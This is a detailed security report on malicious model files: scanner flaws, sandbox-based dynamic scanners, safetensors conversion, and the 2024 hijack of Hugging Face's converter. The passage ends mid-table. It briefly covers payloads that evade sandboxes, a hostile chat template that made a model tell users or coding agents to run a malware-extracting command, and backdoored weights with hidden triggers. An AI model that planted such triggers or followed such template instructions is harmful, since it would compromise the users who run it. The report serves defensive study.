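ClamAV, which Hugging Face runs on every file, had a flaw of this kind in its zip reader. ClamAV (2026) reported on August 7 that versions 1.5.0 to 1.5.3 could write past the end of an allocated block of memory while indexing a zip archive. Kevin Stubbings of GitHub's security team found the error, and version 1.5.4 fixed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20337* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and warns that an attacker could shut down the scanning process by submitting a crafted zip file. The flaw matters to model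 hubs because standard PyTorch files are zip archives, and a crash would leave the file without a verdict.

Such errors can go unnoticed for years. On July 1, ClamAV (2026) announced a fix for an overflow that had been in its 7z archive reader since 2009. Trail of Bits had found it in collaboration with Anthropic. In Red Hat's bug tracker, Balasubramanian (2026, *Bug 2496820*) lists a crash as the main consequence but adds "or possibly other expanded impacts". The July and August releases together fixed 15 numbered vulnerabilities in the code that reads or unpacks files. One let an archive fill the scanner's temporary storage, and another, on Windows, let an archive place files outside the scanner's temporary folder.

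AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-20260 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025) describes a potentially more serious flaw in ClamAV's PDF reader that could let an attacker run any code on the scanning machine. The attacker would only need to get a crafted PDF scanned, so uploading one to a hub that scans every file would be enough.

PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are written in Python, where memory errors of this kind are much less common. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) describes Fickling as safe to run on potentially malicious files. That applies to its analysis, but Fickling also has a function that checks a pickle and then loads it if the result is "likely safe". While the bug in its allowlist was present, a wrong verdict from that check would have let the attacker's code run. An operator who uses this function needs the same isolation as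 for any other way of loading the file.

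## What does loading a file in a sandbox and watching it add?

A dynamic scan uses the framework's own loader, so it can open any packaging that the victim's software can open. It also records what the file does, so an unfamiliar function name does not hide an attack. Ali and Case tested this on 29 malicious files that follow published methods of evading static scanners. Fifteen call various dangerous functions, ten package the pickle in different ways, and four misuse TensorFlow operations. Their dynamic scanner, ModelShield, detected all 29. The best of the four static scanners tested, ModelAudit, detected 19.

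Loading a file in a sandbox and watching it risks running the attacker's code. It also takes seconds per file rather than a fraction of a second, and it cannot detect a payload that stays inactive.

### The steps of a scan

Researchers have published at least four dynamic scanners for models since 2024: ModelTracer, DynaHug, RE-MOAT and ModelShield. All of them work in roughly the same way:

1. The scanner chooses a loader. ModelShield compares the file's extension with a list of 36 formats and reads the first bytes if the extension is ambiguous. It then picks one of five prepared environments, each with different frameworks installed.
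2. It starts a separate process inside the sandbox and loads the model there. ModelShield limits the process's computing time, memory, open files and child processes. It also runs the loaded model on an invented input, such as a random image for a vision model, because some payloads act only at that point.
3. A tracer records the system calls that the process makes.
4. The scanner separates the calls that the model caused from those that the framework would have made anyway.
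5. It classifies what remains as harmless or malicious.

ModelTracer and DynaHug trace the process that loads the file with strace, a standard Linux tool that interrupts the process at every system call. RE-MOAT uses a debugger that works in the same way. The interruptions slow loading, and a program can detect this kind of tracing. ModelShield uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. It adds less delay, and the traced process cannot detect it.

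### Why a harmless model can look suspicious

The fourth step is the hardest because the kernel's record doesn't show which system calls the model file caused. Loading one PyTorch model can produce thousands of calls, most of them from the framework, the graphics-card software and the operating system's library loader.

Some of this routine activity resembles an attack. A framework may read the file that describes the processor to choose its fastest routines, and an attacker may read the same file to profile the machine. Loading a Keras model can start `uname`, a program that reports the operating system's name.

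Loading a harmless model sometimes opens a socket too, which is the object a program uses for network communication. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes a harmless Hugging Face model that opened one on the loopback address, which a computer uses to communicate with itself, so nothing left the machine. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) traces a socket call in another harmless model to Hugging Face's download library. Loading the model imported that library, and one of the library's dependencies ran a network check when imported. The detection tool ModelTracer flagged both models because it treats any new socket as suspicious.

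The four scanners deal with this problem in different ways:

| Scanner | When it watches | What it flags | Isolation in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer (2024) | Loading | Any call on a short list | Docker container |
| DynaHug (April 2026) | Loading | Unusual numbers of calls | Docker container inside a cloud virtual machine |
| RE-MOAT (June 2026) | Loading and running | Any action missing from an allowlist | Container |
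| ModelShield (November 2026) | Loading and running | Sequences of calls that match known harmful behaviour | Virtual machine |

### ModelTracer: a list of suspicious calls

ModelTracer's developers loaded 12,973 models in Docker containers and recorded Python's activity and the system calls. The tool looks for four system calls, which create a socket, connect to an address, start a program and change a file's permissions, and for Python functions that execute text as code. The developers reviewed the flagged models by hand, and according to Ali and Case, 84% were false alarms.

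The 84% figure is compatible with a low false-alarm rate because malicious models are so rare on a real hub. When Nambiar and colleagues ran ModelTracer on 2,025 harmless text-generation models, it flagged none. In the same test, it missed 265 of the 2,025 malicious models because its short list did not cover everything those models did.

### DynaHug: learning what is normal

Nambiar and colleagues built DynaHug, a scanner that learns how harmless models behave when loaded instead of using a list of forbidden calls. In Docker, they loaded 2,000 of the most-liked Hugging Face models for a single task, such as text generation, and counted how often each model made each system call. They then trained a one-class classifier, a program that learns from examples of one group, here harmless models, and flags anything too different from them. This suits a hub that has millions of harmless models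 and few malicious ones.

Among text-generation models, DynaHug flagged one of 2,025 harmless ones. It caught all 25 real malicious models and 1,986 of the 2,000 that the researchers had made by adding payloads to harmless files. Half of those 2,000 used functions from little-known public packages, and DynaHug caught 986 of these 1,000, whereas PickleScan caught 44. DynaHug did less well on models for other tasks. It flagged 28 of 2,004 harmless text-classification models, and among models that turn text into numbers for other programs, it missed four of the 17 real malicious ones.

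Counting how often each call occurred, rather than recording only whether it occurred, reduced the number of missed malicious models from 339 to 14. The most informative counts were for calls that create and coordinate threads and processes, which a payload needs to start another program.

This approach works only if the scanned model resembles the training models. Ali and Case ran DynaHug on a test set published by Kellas and colleagues, with 252 harmless and 84 malicious files, and it flagged all of them, including the harmless ones. Ali and Case attribute this to DynaHug's training on text-generation models, since the test set covers other tasks and libraries. Nambiar and colleagues note that the recorded calls also vary with the software and hardware used for loading, so a change of environment may have contributed.

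### RE-MOAT: an allowlist of actions

RE-MOAT is based on the observation that models behave far more alike than ordinary programs do. A text editor and a web browser legitimately do different things, but PyTorch carries out most of the work for any PyTorch model. Digregorio and colleagues could therefore write one list of expected actions for each framework and each phase, such as loading or running.

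RE-MOAT's list for PyTorch allows a model to read the Python installation and its own folder while it loads, write to PyTorch's temporary files, print to the screen and check the time. RE-MOAT flags a model that accesses the network or starts a program, because neither action is on the list. The researchers based the lists on 600 harmless models that they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new entry by hand. The five lists have between 4 and 21 entries each. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could add another framework in one or two working days.

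RE-MOAT finishes most of the framework's background activity before it starts tracing. A controlling program first imports the libraries, looks for graphics cards and completes any other setup. It then sends the tracer a start signal, loads the model and sends a stop signal. The network check that caused ModelTracer's error happens before the start signal, so RE-MOAT does not attribute it to the model.

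RE-MOAT scanned 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. It flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by manual inspection that all 23 were malicious. This is strong evidence of a low false-alarm rate. It is little evidence of how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed, because the researchers inspected only the flagged files and the scan covered only loading.

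The test set from Kellas and colleagues gives a better idea of what RE-MOAT misses, although the count depends on which files are considered malicious. Digregorio and colleagues removed three files that work only on Windows and relabelled one that contained no payload, which left 80 malicious files. RE-MOAT caught 59 of them. Of the 21 it passed, 18 only print a message or do something equally harmless, one has a syntax error, one prepares code without running it and one calls a script that is not in the test set. Digregorio and colleagues consider all 21 harmless and report no misses, but RE-MOAT missed 26% of the malicious files by the original labels.

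In a separate test, RE-MOAT also detected all 31 demonstration attacks without a specific rule for any of them. Four of the attacks used a Keras weakness that was not yet public. The team had found it while studying RE-MOAT's records of harmless models, which showed one type of layer loading a second, less safe model from outside the file.

### ModelShield: tracing each call to its cause

ModelShield labels system calls with the operation that caused them. It wraps the framework's loading and running functions so that each sets a tag in the kernel when it starts. The eBPF program adds this tag to every system call the thread makes and copies it to any thread or process the model creates. If a pickle starts a command shell, ModelShield can still trace the shell's system calls to the loading of that pickle.

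ModelShield then compares the tagged calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, most of which have several steps. One pattern for credential theft matches when a process reads a file of secrets, connects to an outside address and sends roughly as much data as it read, allowing for encoding. The size condition helps exclude a model that reads a network configuration file and separately downloads its weights.

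On the test set from Kellas and colleagues, ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files. It detected 47 of the 84 malicious files and missed 37, for these reasons:

| Why ModelShield missed the file | Files |
|---|---|
| It only printed text | 16 |
| It only wrote a file to a harmless location | 4 |
| It did nothing harmful for another reason, such as preparing code without running it | 3 |
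| It needed a package that the researchers had not installed | 5 |
| It worked only on Windows | 4 |
| Its payload contained a programming error | 2 |
| It called a file that was not supplied | 2 |
| It contained no payload and had the wrong label | 1 |

When the researchers installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected those five files as well, which raised the total to 52.

### How a scanner that misses 37 files can still be useful

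PickleScan missed only five of the same 84 files, far fewer than ModelShield, but the two tools detect different things. PickleScan flags files that name a dangerous function, even if the function only prints a greeting, while ModelShield flags files that do something harmful during the scan.

Excluding the mislabelled file, the 23 that did nothing harmful and the two with programming errors leaves 58 files that could harm someone under the right conditions. ModelShield caught 47 of them (81%), or 52 (90%) with the extra packages. Four of the remaining six would run on a Windows user's computer, and a hub whose scanner runs only on Linux would have passed them.

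A hub might also want to know about harmless demonstrations, such as files that print a message through a dangerous function. Such a file shows that its author can run code on the computer of anyone who loads it, and the author could replace the message with harmful code in the next commit. A static scan is better than a sandbox at finding these files.

ModelShield's main advantage is that it raises few false alarms. Ali and Case ran their four static scanners on 10,000 of the models they had collected from public hubs. Together they flagged 565 models, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious, so reviewers would have had to examine about 70 models for each malicious one. ModelShield detected five of the eight. Two of the other three crashed the framework before their payloads could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it.

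Finding no false alarms in 252 files is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 1.2% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. That scanner would raise about 12,000 false alarms on a million harmless models.

### What ModelShield found on public hubs

Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. At the time of the scan, Hugging Face's own scanner had fully flagged six of them and partly flagged one. In September, 29 were still online.

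Most of the 41 were probably tests or demonstrations of ways past the scanners rather than attacks on users. The names of 31 repositories include "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept). Ali and Case describe two as real malware. One was a fake language model whose file was only 10.2 kilobytes, when the weights should have been about 300 megabytes. It gave a remote attacker control of the computer that loaded it, and people had downloaded it 108 times in three days. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers.

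The researchers classify 19 of the 41 models as acting when someone runs them rather than when they load. DynaHug would miss these, and other scanners that stop after loading could too. The static scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41, but the comparison favours ModelShield because the list contains only models that ModelShield found.

The scan also showed that fixed patterns can miss an unfamiliar action. Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. It found one model that ran an unwanted command, and the researchers added a pattern for it. GPT-5.5 also flagged harmless models, one with high confidence, so the team reviews its suggestions by hand.

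### What would it cost to scan a whole hub?

On virtual machines with four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds to scan a model, and 90% of scans finished within 35.5 seconds.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26. Scanning each one once at the median time would take:

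3,273,389 × 12.3 seconds ≈ 40.3 million seconds ≈ 466 machine-days

A hundred such machines could finish in less than five days.

This is only a rough estimate, because a median does not reflect the slowest scans, which add a lot to the total. The mean was 17.8 seconds, which gives about 674 machine-days. Neither figure includes download time. Ali and Case also limited files to 5 gigabytes, which excludes many large language models. A repository can also contain several model files.

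However, many repositories do not need this kind of scan. Loading a safetensors file does not run code, so a parser can check its structure with less computation. The studies described earlier found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, and in 9.3% of a later sample of popular repositories created from July 2025 onwards. If the share for the whole hub fell between these figures, scanning only the repositories with pickle files would take between about 63 and 303 machine-days at the mean scan time. The true share of repositories that need scanning is uncertain because popular repositories may not be typical, and a few other formats can also run code.

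Keeping up with new uploads would be easier than scanning the backlog. The 105,000 Hugging Face models in the study arrived over 42 days, or 2,500 a day, and one ModelShield instance can process about 4,856 a day. The sample may not include every upload, and a hub that repeated the scan after each commit would need more capacity. It could reduce that need by reusing results for identical files, as long as it rescanned them when the scanner improved. Even so, computing time does not seem to be the main obstacle.

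### What the sandbox does not reveal

A dynamic scan covers only what a file does on one machine during a short period. It can miss a payload that waits for a certain date or input, or one that stays inactive when it detects a virtual machine. Nambiar and colleagues tested their scanner, DynaHug, on four attacks they built using delays, virtual-machine checks, disguised code or a payload delivered in stages. DynaHug caught all four, and it caught the virtual-machine check because the check involved extra file reads. The test was small, though, and their paper otherwise assumes that attackers do not use anti-debugging techniques.

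Digregorio and colleagues built no defences against such evasion into RE-MOAT, and they knew of no model in circulation that used it. If hubs adopted dynamic scans widely, attackers would have more reason to evade them.

Missing packages are a more immediate problem. Digregorio and colleagues had to exclude 10,815 of their 88,789 files, about 12%, because the files needed software that the team had not installed. A scanner can install the packages a repository requires, but they may be malicious, so it has to install them inside the sandbox too. If a hub doesn't install them, it should mark the file as unscanned.

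Some malware does nothing when the model loads. In the larger of the November GGUF attacks, Düzgün found a Windows program after the last tensor, in a part of the file that the loader never reads. The chat template made the model tell users to run a command that extracted the program. Loading the file and giving the model a test prompt would produce only text, and the harm would begin when a person or a coding agent followed the instruction. A static check can find the hidden program by comparing the end of the last tensor with the end of the file.

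Ali and Case recommend using both static and dynamic scans. A static scan uses few enough resources to run on every file and can find payloads that stay inactive. A dynamic scan can then examine files in formats that run code, including those the static scanner could not read.

### Isolation in the studies and on the hubs

Three of the four studies loaded models in containers, which share the host's kernel. DynaHug's container was inside a cloud virtual machine, so a model that escaped the container would still have been inside the virtual machine. ModelShield ran models in virtual machines that held no sensitive data. The studies tested detection, so their results do not show how well any of these sandboxes would withstand an escape attempt.

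Network access also affects what a scan can detect. RE-MOAT checks each system call as the process makes it, so it can record an attempted connection even if the sandbox blocks it. ModelShield's patterns for data theft only match if the process sends data, which it may never do if the connection fails. A payload that downloads its harmful part would also stop early if the network is blocked. An operator who blocks the network for safety may therefore see less of an attack, though an attempted connection is often suspicious enough to justify a review.

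No hub is publicly known to run dynamic scans on uploads, and Digregorio and colleagues describe Hugging Face's scanners as static. In October 2025, Hugging Face's partner VirusTotal announced that it was adding support for specialized model scanners. It named three, two of which, PickleScan and ModelScan, are also static.

Outside researchers Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face models until August 19, 2026. They scanned 224,164 models and found another 105 malicious ones. They describe two of these as real malware. ModelShield detected one within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. It detected the other, which collected credentials and gave an attacker remote control, after three hours. Hugging Face disabled access to that model after the researchers reported it.

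## How does conversion to safetensors work, and what does it leave unchanged?

A converter copies the tensors from a pickle file into a new file whose format has no place for code. Unlike a scanner, it does not have to determine whether the pickle is malicious. Someone who loads only the new file is safe from code in the old pickle, even if no scanner would have detected the attack. The converter still has to read the pickle once, so malicious code could run during conversion.

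Hugging Face runs a public converter as a Space, a containerized application on its servers. Anyone can enter the name of a public model, including one they do not own. The script `convert.py` then reads the model's PyTorch file, writes a safetensors copy and proposes adding it to the model's repository.

### Why the converter has to interpret the pickle

The numbers in a PyTorch file sit in separate blocks that contain no code, but a converter cannot simply copy the blocks and ignore the pickle, because the blocks don't record the type of their numbers, their shape or the layer they belong to. In the two-layer model described earlier, the block with the first layer's weights is 32 bytes long. Those bytes could be eight 4-byte numbers or four 8-byte numbers, and eight numbers could form a 2 by 4 grid, a 4 by 2 grid or a single row.

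The pickle supplies the missing details by storing, for each tensor, a name and instructions to call PyTorch's tensor-building function. The arguments specify the block, the number type, the starting position, the shape and the stride (how far to move through the block to reach the next row or column). The first layer's weights are 32-bit numbers starting at position 0, with a shape of 2 by 4 and strides of 4 and 1.

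A converter turns this into a safetensors header entry with the tensor's name, the type "F32", the shape [2, 4] and two offsets 32 bytes apart. The other three tensors need 8, 8 and 4 bytes, so the buffer is 52 bytes long. The header has no field for strides, so the converter has to arrange each tensor's numbers row by row before writing them.

### From PyTorch file to pull request

Hugging Face's conversion script normally stops if the repository already has a safetensors file or if the converter's bot has already proposed converting the same version. Otherwise, it downloads the weights to a temporary folder. For models made for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, it fetches `pytorch_model.bin` or, for large models, the set of files that replaces it. For other libraries, it tries every file ending in `.bin` or `.ckpt`.

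The script loads each file in PyTorch's restricted `weights_only` mode. Some files store the tensors in an entry named `state_dict`, alongside other data such as optimizer state. From these files, the script keeps only the tensors.

The conversion script next handles tensors that share memory. Many language models use one large table both to read words and to choose the next word. PyTorch can store this table once under two names, but a safetensors file cannot, so saving both names would write the table twice. The script therefore groups the names that share memory and keeps one name from each group, whose tensor must cover the whole block of memory. If no tensor in the group does, the conversion fails. The script records each dropped name in the file's header, paired with the name that replaces it.

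To choose which name to keep, the script reads the model's class name from the repository's `config.json` and looks up that class in Transformers. It considers only classes that are part of the library, so this step does not run Python code from the repository.

After writing the new file, the script checks its size and stops with an error if:

(new size − old size) ÷ old size > 0.01

A 500-megabyte file can therefore become a file of up to 505 megabytes. The check has no lower limit, so it can detect a table that the script wrote twice but not missing data. A lower limit would be hard to set, because a file that contained optimizer state should shrink.

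The script then reloads the new file and checks that every tensor exactly matches the copy in memory. This detects errors in writing but not in reading, because both sides of the comparison depend on the same first load. The script has a reading error of this kind. When a user asks it to convert a particular version of a repository and the model is split into several files, it takes the index from that version but the weights from the default one. The comparison would still succeed. It would also prove little if malicious code had taken over the converter.

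An older version of Hugging Face's script also tested Transformers models by running them on made-up input and comparing the results. It loaded the "original" and "converted" models with identical commands from the same folder, so it probably compared one model with itself. Removing the test may therefore have made little difference.

Finally, the script opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can merge, close or ignore. The request adds the new files and deletes nothing. Its standard message describes the new file as equivalent to the old one but safe, and ends with "Feel free to ignore this PR."

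### Three ways to read the pickle

The older script read pickles with PyTorch's ordinary loader, which calls any function specified in the file. This let researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hijack the hosted converter in 2024. A converter can avoid the ordinary loader by restricting which functions the file can call or by reading the file without calling any.

| Method | Functions the file can call | Files it can read | Main remaining risk |
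|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loader | Any function installed on the machine | Nearly all, if the right libraries are installed | The file's author controls the process |
| Restricted loader | Those on an allowlist | Files that need only those functions | Flaws in the loader, or harmful use of a permitted function |
| Parser that extracts tensors | None | Files whose recipes the parser recognizes | Flaws in the parser |

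PyTorch's `weights_only` mode is a restricted loader. According to *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's notice to PyTorch developers, it loads dictionaries of ordinary tensors but rejects files that contain a whole model object. Some other contents, such as NumPy arrays, load only if the user adds the necessary functions to the allowlist.

The mode has had serious flaws of its own. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), published in April 2025, describes one that let a file run commands even with `weights_only` switched on, and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. OSV lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and version 2.6.0 as fixed. The person who found the flaw points out in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had described this mode as safe. Users who knew that ordinary loading was dangerous had switched to `weights_only` for protection.

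A second flaw followed in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that the loader did not properly check a pickle's instructions or the details of its storages. A crafted file could corrupt the loader's memory and possibly run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) lists the fix in version 2.10.0, so a converter on any version from 2.6 to 2.9 is protected against the first flaw but not the second.

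An overly generous allowlist did not cause these flaws, and a shorter one might not have prevented them. The restricted loader is still a large improvement, because an attacker needs a flaw in PyTorch, whereas the ordinary loader runs hostile code by design. But operators still have to update the restricted loader promptly and keep it in a sandbox.

Operators can also enforce the restriction from outside the program. PyTorch's *Miscellaneous Environment Variables* lists a setting that forces `weights_only` on even where the code specifies ordinary loading. This is useful for a worker that relies on many libraries, some of which turn the protection off. Another setting turns the restriction off wherever the code does not specify a mode. That would not affect `convert.py`, which turns `weights_only` on explicitly, but it could expose other programs on the same worker.

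A parser goes further than either loader because it never imports the functions that a file names, so the file cannot run them. It can work through the pickle's instructions on its own stack, much as the scanner DITTO does, and treat each function name as plain text. When it reaches a recipe for a tensor, it records the arguments and copies the matching bytes from the storage. It stops at any recipe it does not recognize.

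This suits a converter, which needs only names, shapes and numbers. However, somebody has to add support for every legitimate recipe, including those for unusual number types and PyTorch's older file layout. The parser also has to check that each shape and starting position fits inside its storage, since the file's author chose those values. Careless checks of this kind contributed to the flaw of January 2026. Writing the parser in a memory-safe language would reduce the danger but would not stop a file from exhausting the worker's memory or time.

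### An allowlist for each library

The restricted loader's short allowlist blocks many harmless models, as described earlier. Kellas and colleagues ran the test that Pradhan and colleagues cite, and they give the total as 1,426 repositories, not 1,496. The 219 repositories with a blocked model offered only pickle files and had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Since `convert.py` uses the same loader, it should fail on these models too, leaving them available only as pickles.

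Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to load more of these models by creating a separate allowlist for each library. A harmless pickle should need only the functions that rebuild a particular class of model and its contents, so PickleBall can find most of them in the library's source code before it reads any model file.

PickleBall begins with the class that the library's loading function returns. If the class has its own `__reduce__` recipe, PickleBall permits the function in the recipe and adds the types of the function's arguments to a queue. If it doesn't, PickleBall permits the class itself and queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes. PickleBall then does the same for each class in the queue until the queue is empty.

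PickleBall produces two lists, one of names that the pickle can import and a much shorter one of functions it can call. For flair, a text-analysis library, it permits 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. Separating the lists matters because a pickle often needs to refer to a class without calling a function.

Python programmers do not have to declare the type of each attribute, so this analysis misses some legitimate names. When a pickle imports a name that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if code later tries to use it. Many of the missing names belong to leftover training details that the model does not need to run. Twelve flair models loaded correctly despite missing names.

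Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and `weights_only` on the 252 harmless and 84 malicious models in their test set. Both blocked all 84 malicious models. They differed on the harmless ones:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by `weights_only` | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
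| Twelve other libraries | 157 | 157 | 155 |
| **Total** | **252** | **157 (62.3%)** | **201 (79.8%)** |

PickleBall failed on 51 harmless models, about 20%, and 44 of those were YOLO models. The main cause was that some files refer to a class by a shortened module name, while PickleBall's list has the full name. This looks easier to fix than a flaw in the method itself. The researchers chose libraries that define their own model classes, so neither tool's failure rate applies to the hub as a whole.

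PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is less informative than it looks. Any sensible allowlist would exclude the functions those models called, because they have no part in building a model. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, although they knew of no such attack. PickleBall also borrows PyTorch's allowlist for some classes, so it may share the weakness that Pradhan and colleagues exploited by replacing the code behind a trusted name.

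PickleBall runs fast enough for a hub to use. Creating a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. Maintaining it would take more effort. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their analysis worked, and the lists need updating when a library changes. A hub would also have to know which library made a file before opening it, and the uploader usually supplies that information.

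### Why most conversions never reach the main repository

A successful conversion does little for users who keep loading the old file. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, collected about 43,600 of the conversion tool's pull requests, covering 35,094 repositories. Owners had merged only 13.9% of the pull requests. Another 83.5% were still open, and owners had presumably closed most of the rest without merging.

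Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may not trust the tool or the format. Hugging Face's own staff merged 93% of the requests they made, which fits that explanation but also fits the simpler one that many owners had not asked for a conversion. Anyone can request a conversion of anyone else's model, and the proposal comes with a message telling the owner they can ignore it. Some owners had probably stopped maintaining their models. The share of requests that owners merged rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, so resistance to the format may have been fading.

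The researchers found 27 requests with at least two comments from people, and a common concern was whether the new file worked. Developers reported files that would not load, models that performed worse after conversion, and one case in which the output came from the base model instead of the owner's refined version. The tensor comparison makes it unlikely that the script often changes the numbers. Mistakes in handling shared tensors, or in how another program matches names to layers, seem more likely. Twenty-seven discussions are too few to show how common any of these problems is.

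Merging does not remove the pickle file either. In a separate sample, Casey and colleagues followed 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and still received updates from their owners in 2024. The conversion tool made 95.7% of the commits that added safetensors files. But of the repositories that converted, 394 (98.7%) kept the old PyTorch file.

Owners may want to keep the original pickle file because older programs may not be able to read safetensors. A hub could reduce the risk without deleting anything by serving the converted copy by default and providing the pickle only on request. The hub could also merge conversions automatically, but the converter would then need permission to change other people's repositories, and anyone who took over the converter would gain the same permission.

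### The converter's place in Transformers

The converter's page on the Hugging Face hub, *safetensors/convert*, lists it as running. A Hugging Face employee updated `convert.py` more than two years after the project began, but its dependency file is nearly as old as the project. The page does not show which version of PyTorch the converter uses, so outsiders cannot tell whether that version has the fixes for the two `weights_only` flaws.

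An open pull request can still protect users, because Transformers can load a model from one. The library gained this ability in *Make using safetensors files automated*, which applies when a user asks for safetensors and the repository has none. The library looks for an open pull request with a converted copy. If there is none, it asks the public converter to make one, waits for the pull request and loads the model from it. For a public model, the library accepts only a pull request opened by the converter's bot, because anyone else could propose a file under the same title.

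This arrangement makes the converter part of the loading process, so a user may contact it unknowingly and receive weights that the owner has never reviewed. If the user has supplied an access token, the library sends it to the converter along with the model's name. Recent copies of the library still contain code for this feature. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the guide for version 5.17, does not mention the feature but states that Transformers loads safetensors files when they are available.

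The need for conversion should shrink as people save fewer new pickles. NewReleases, a site that reposts software release notes, lists the removal of "non-safe serialization" among the changes in a test release of Transformers 5, so models saved with the new version should be in safetensors format from the start. PyTorch's own save command still writes a pickle, but the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) reports that in April safetensors joined the foundation that hosts PyTorch.

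Old pickle files will remain for years, and new ones still appear next to safe files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle file containing training settings, even though the original developers had released the weights in safetensors.

### What conversion does not clean

`convert.py` would leave such a settings file unchanged. For a Transformers model it converts only the main weights, and for other libraries it skips pickles ending in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.pkl`. It also skips a repository that already has a safetensors file, without checking whether that file matches the pickle beside it. A safetensors file in a repository is therefore no evidence that the other files are safe.

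**Custom Python code.** Some models need code that is not part of Transformers, which their repositories supply as Python files. These files run only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The credential-stealing repositories of November 2026 used such files, and one of them had no weights, so a converter would have had nothing to convert. Hugging Face advises users to name an exact commit when they load custom code, so that the owner's later changes don't affect them. They still have to review the version they choose.

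A tokenizer splits text into pieces, gives each piece a number for the model to process, and turns the model's numbered output back into text. It is usually stored in separate files, which conversion does not change. If someone swapped two entries in its table, the model could output the number for one word and the user would see another. That could matter a great deal if the output were a web address or a command for a coding agent. Comparing tensors would not detect the swap, because the weights would be identical to the original.

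**Chat templates.** These scripts are also separate from the tensors, so converting the weights leaves a hostile one as it was.

**Data in GGUF files.** `convert.py` does not open GGUF files, so in the larger of the November 2026 attacks it would have left the hostile template and the hidden Windows program in place. A converter that copied only the tensors to a new file would leave out the program. Users would still be exposed if the original file stayed on the hub or if the template was copied to the new repository.

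An attacker can train a model to behave normally until it receives a particular input and then produce harmful output. This kind of backdoor consists of ordinary numbers in the model's weights, which a safetensors file can store just as a pickle can. Conversion preserves the backdoor because the script rejects a new file if any number differs from the original. Kellas and colleagues exclude such backdoors from the threats that PickleBall addresses.

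## How could Hugging Face's conversion service be hijacked in 2024?

Auditors described the flaw in Hugging Face's converter nearly a year before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack on it. Dahlgren and colleagues examined the conversion script, `convert.py`, during Trail of Bits' March 2023 audit of the safetensors library. Their finding 8 was that the script opened PyTorch files with the ordinary loader, so a malicious model could run any code on the machine that converted it. In their example, an attacker uploads such a model to Hugging Face, and its code runs on the hub's machine during conversion.

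### The warning in 2023

The auditors rated the attack difficulty "low", which on their scale means that the flaw is well known and that tools for exploiting it are public or easy to script. They left the severity "undetermined", the only such rating among the ten findings, because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on the hub or what safeguards it had there. They had one week to review the library, and the hub's services were not part of their assignment.

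The auditors may have been able to find the answer in the message that the script attaches to its pull requests. They quoted a sentence from that message, and in Hugging Face's copy of the script from about mid-2023, the same message gives the address of the hosted converter.

Dahlgren and colleagues recommended warning people in the short term not to run the script on untrusted files. For the long term, they recommended switching on PyTorch's restricted `weights_only` mode if possible, or else removing the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt but did not change how the script loaded files. Trail of Bits marked the finding "resolved" in the fix review of April 26, 2023.

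EleutherAI, the research group that commissioned the audit, announced the results under the title *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. That conclusion was reasonable for the format but did not apply to the converter, which had to open files in the old format to convert them.

The new warning probably increased the risk to the hosted converter, because it told people who did not trust a file to use that converter, Google Colab or another hosted service instead of their own computer. The confirmation prompt appeared only when someone ran the script from the command line. The hosted converter's web page called the conversion function directly, so its users did not have to confirm anything.

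Sending a suspicious file to someone else's sandbox is sensible only if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing, and Hugging Face's contained the credential of an official account.

Hugging Face has not explained why it did not adopt the restricted loader in 2023. One possible reason is that the loader rejects many harmless models, and the service existed to convert as many as possible.

### Four ordinary design choices

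HiddenLayer, a security firm that sells model scanning, published its attack on February 21, 2024. In HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, the researchers Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz describe a service with four features that were each useful for conversion but dangerous in combination:

| Feature | Why the service had it | What it offered an attacker |
|---|---|---|
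| Ordinary PyTorch loader | It reads nearly every PyTorch file | A submitted file could run code |
| Bot token in the same container | The script opened a pull request after converting the model | That code could read the token |
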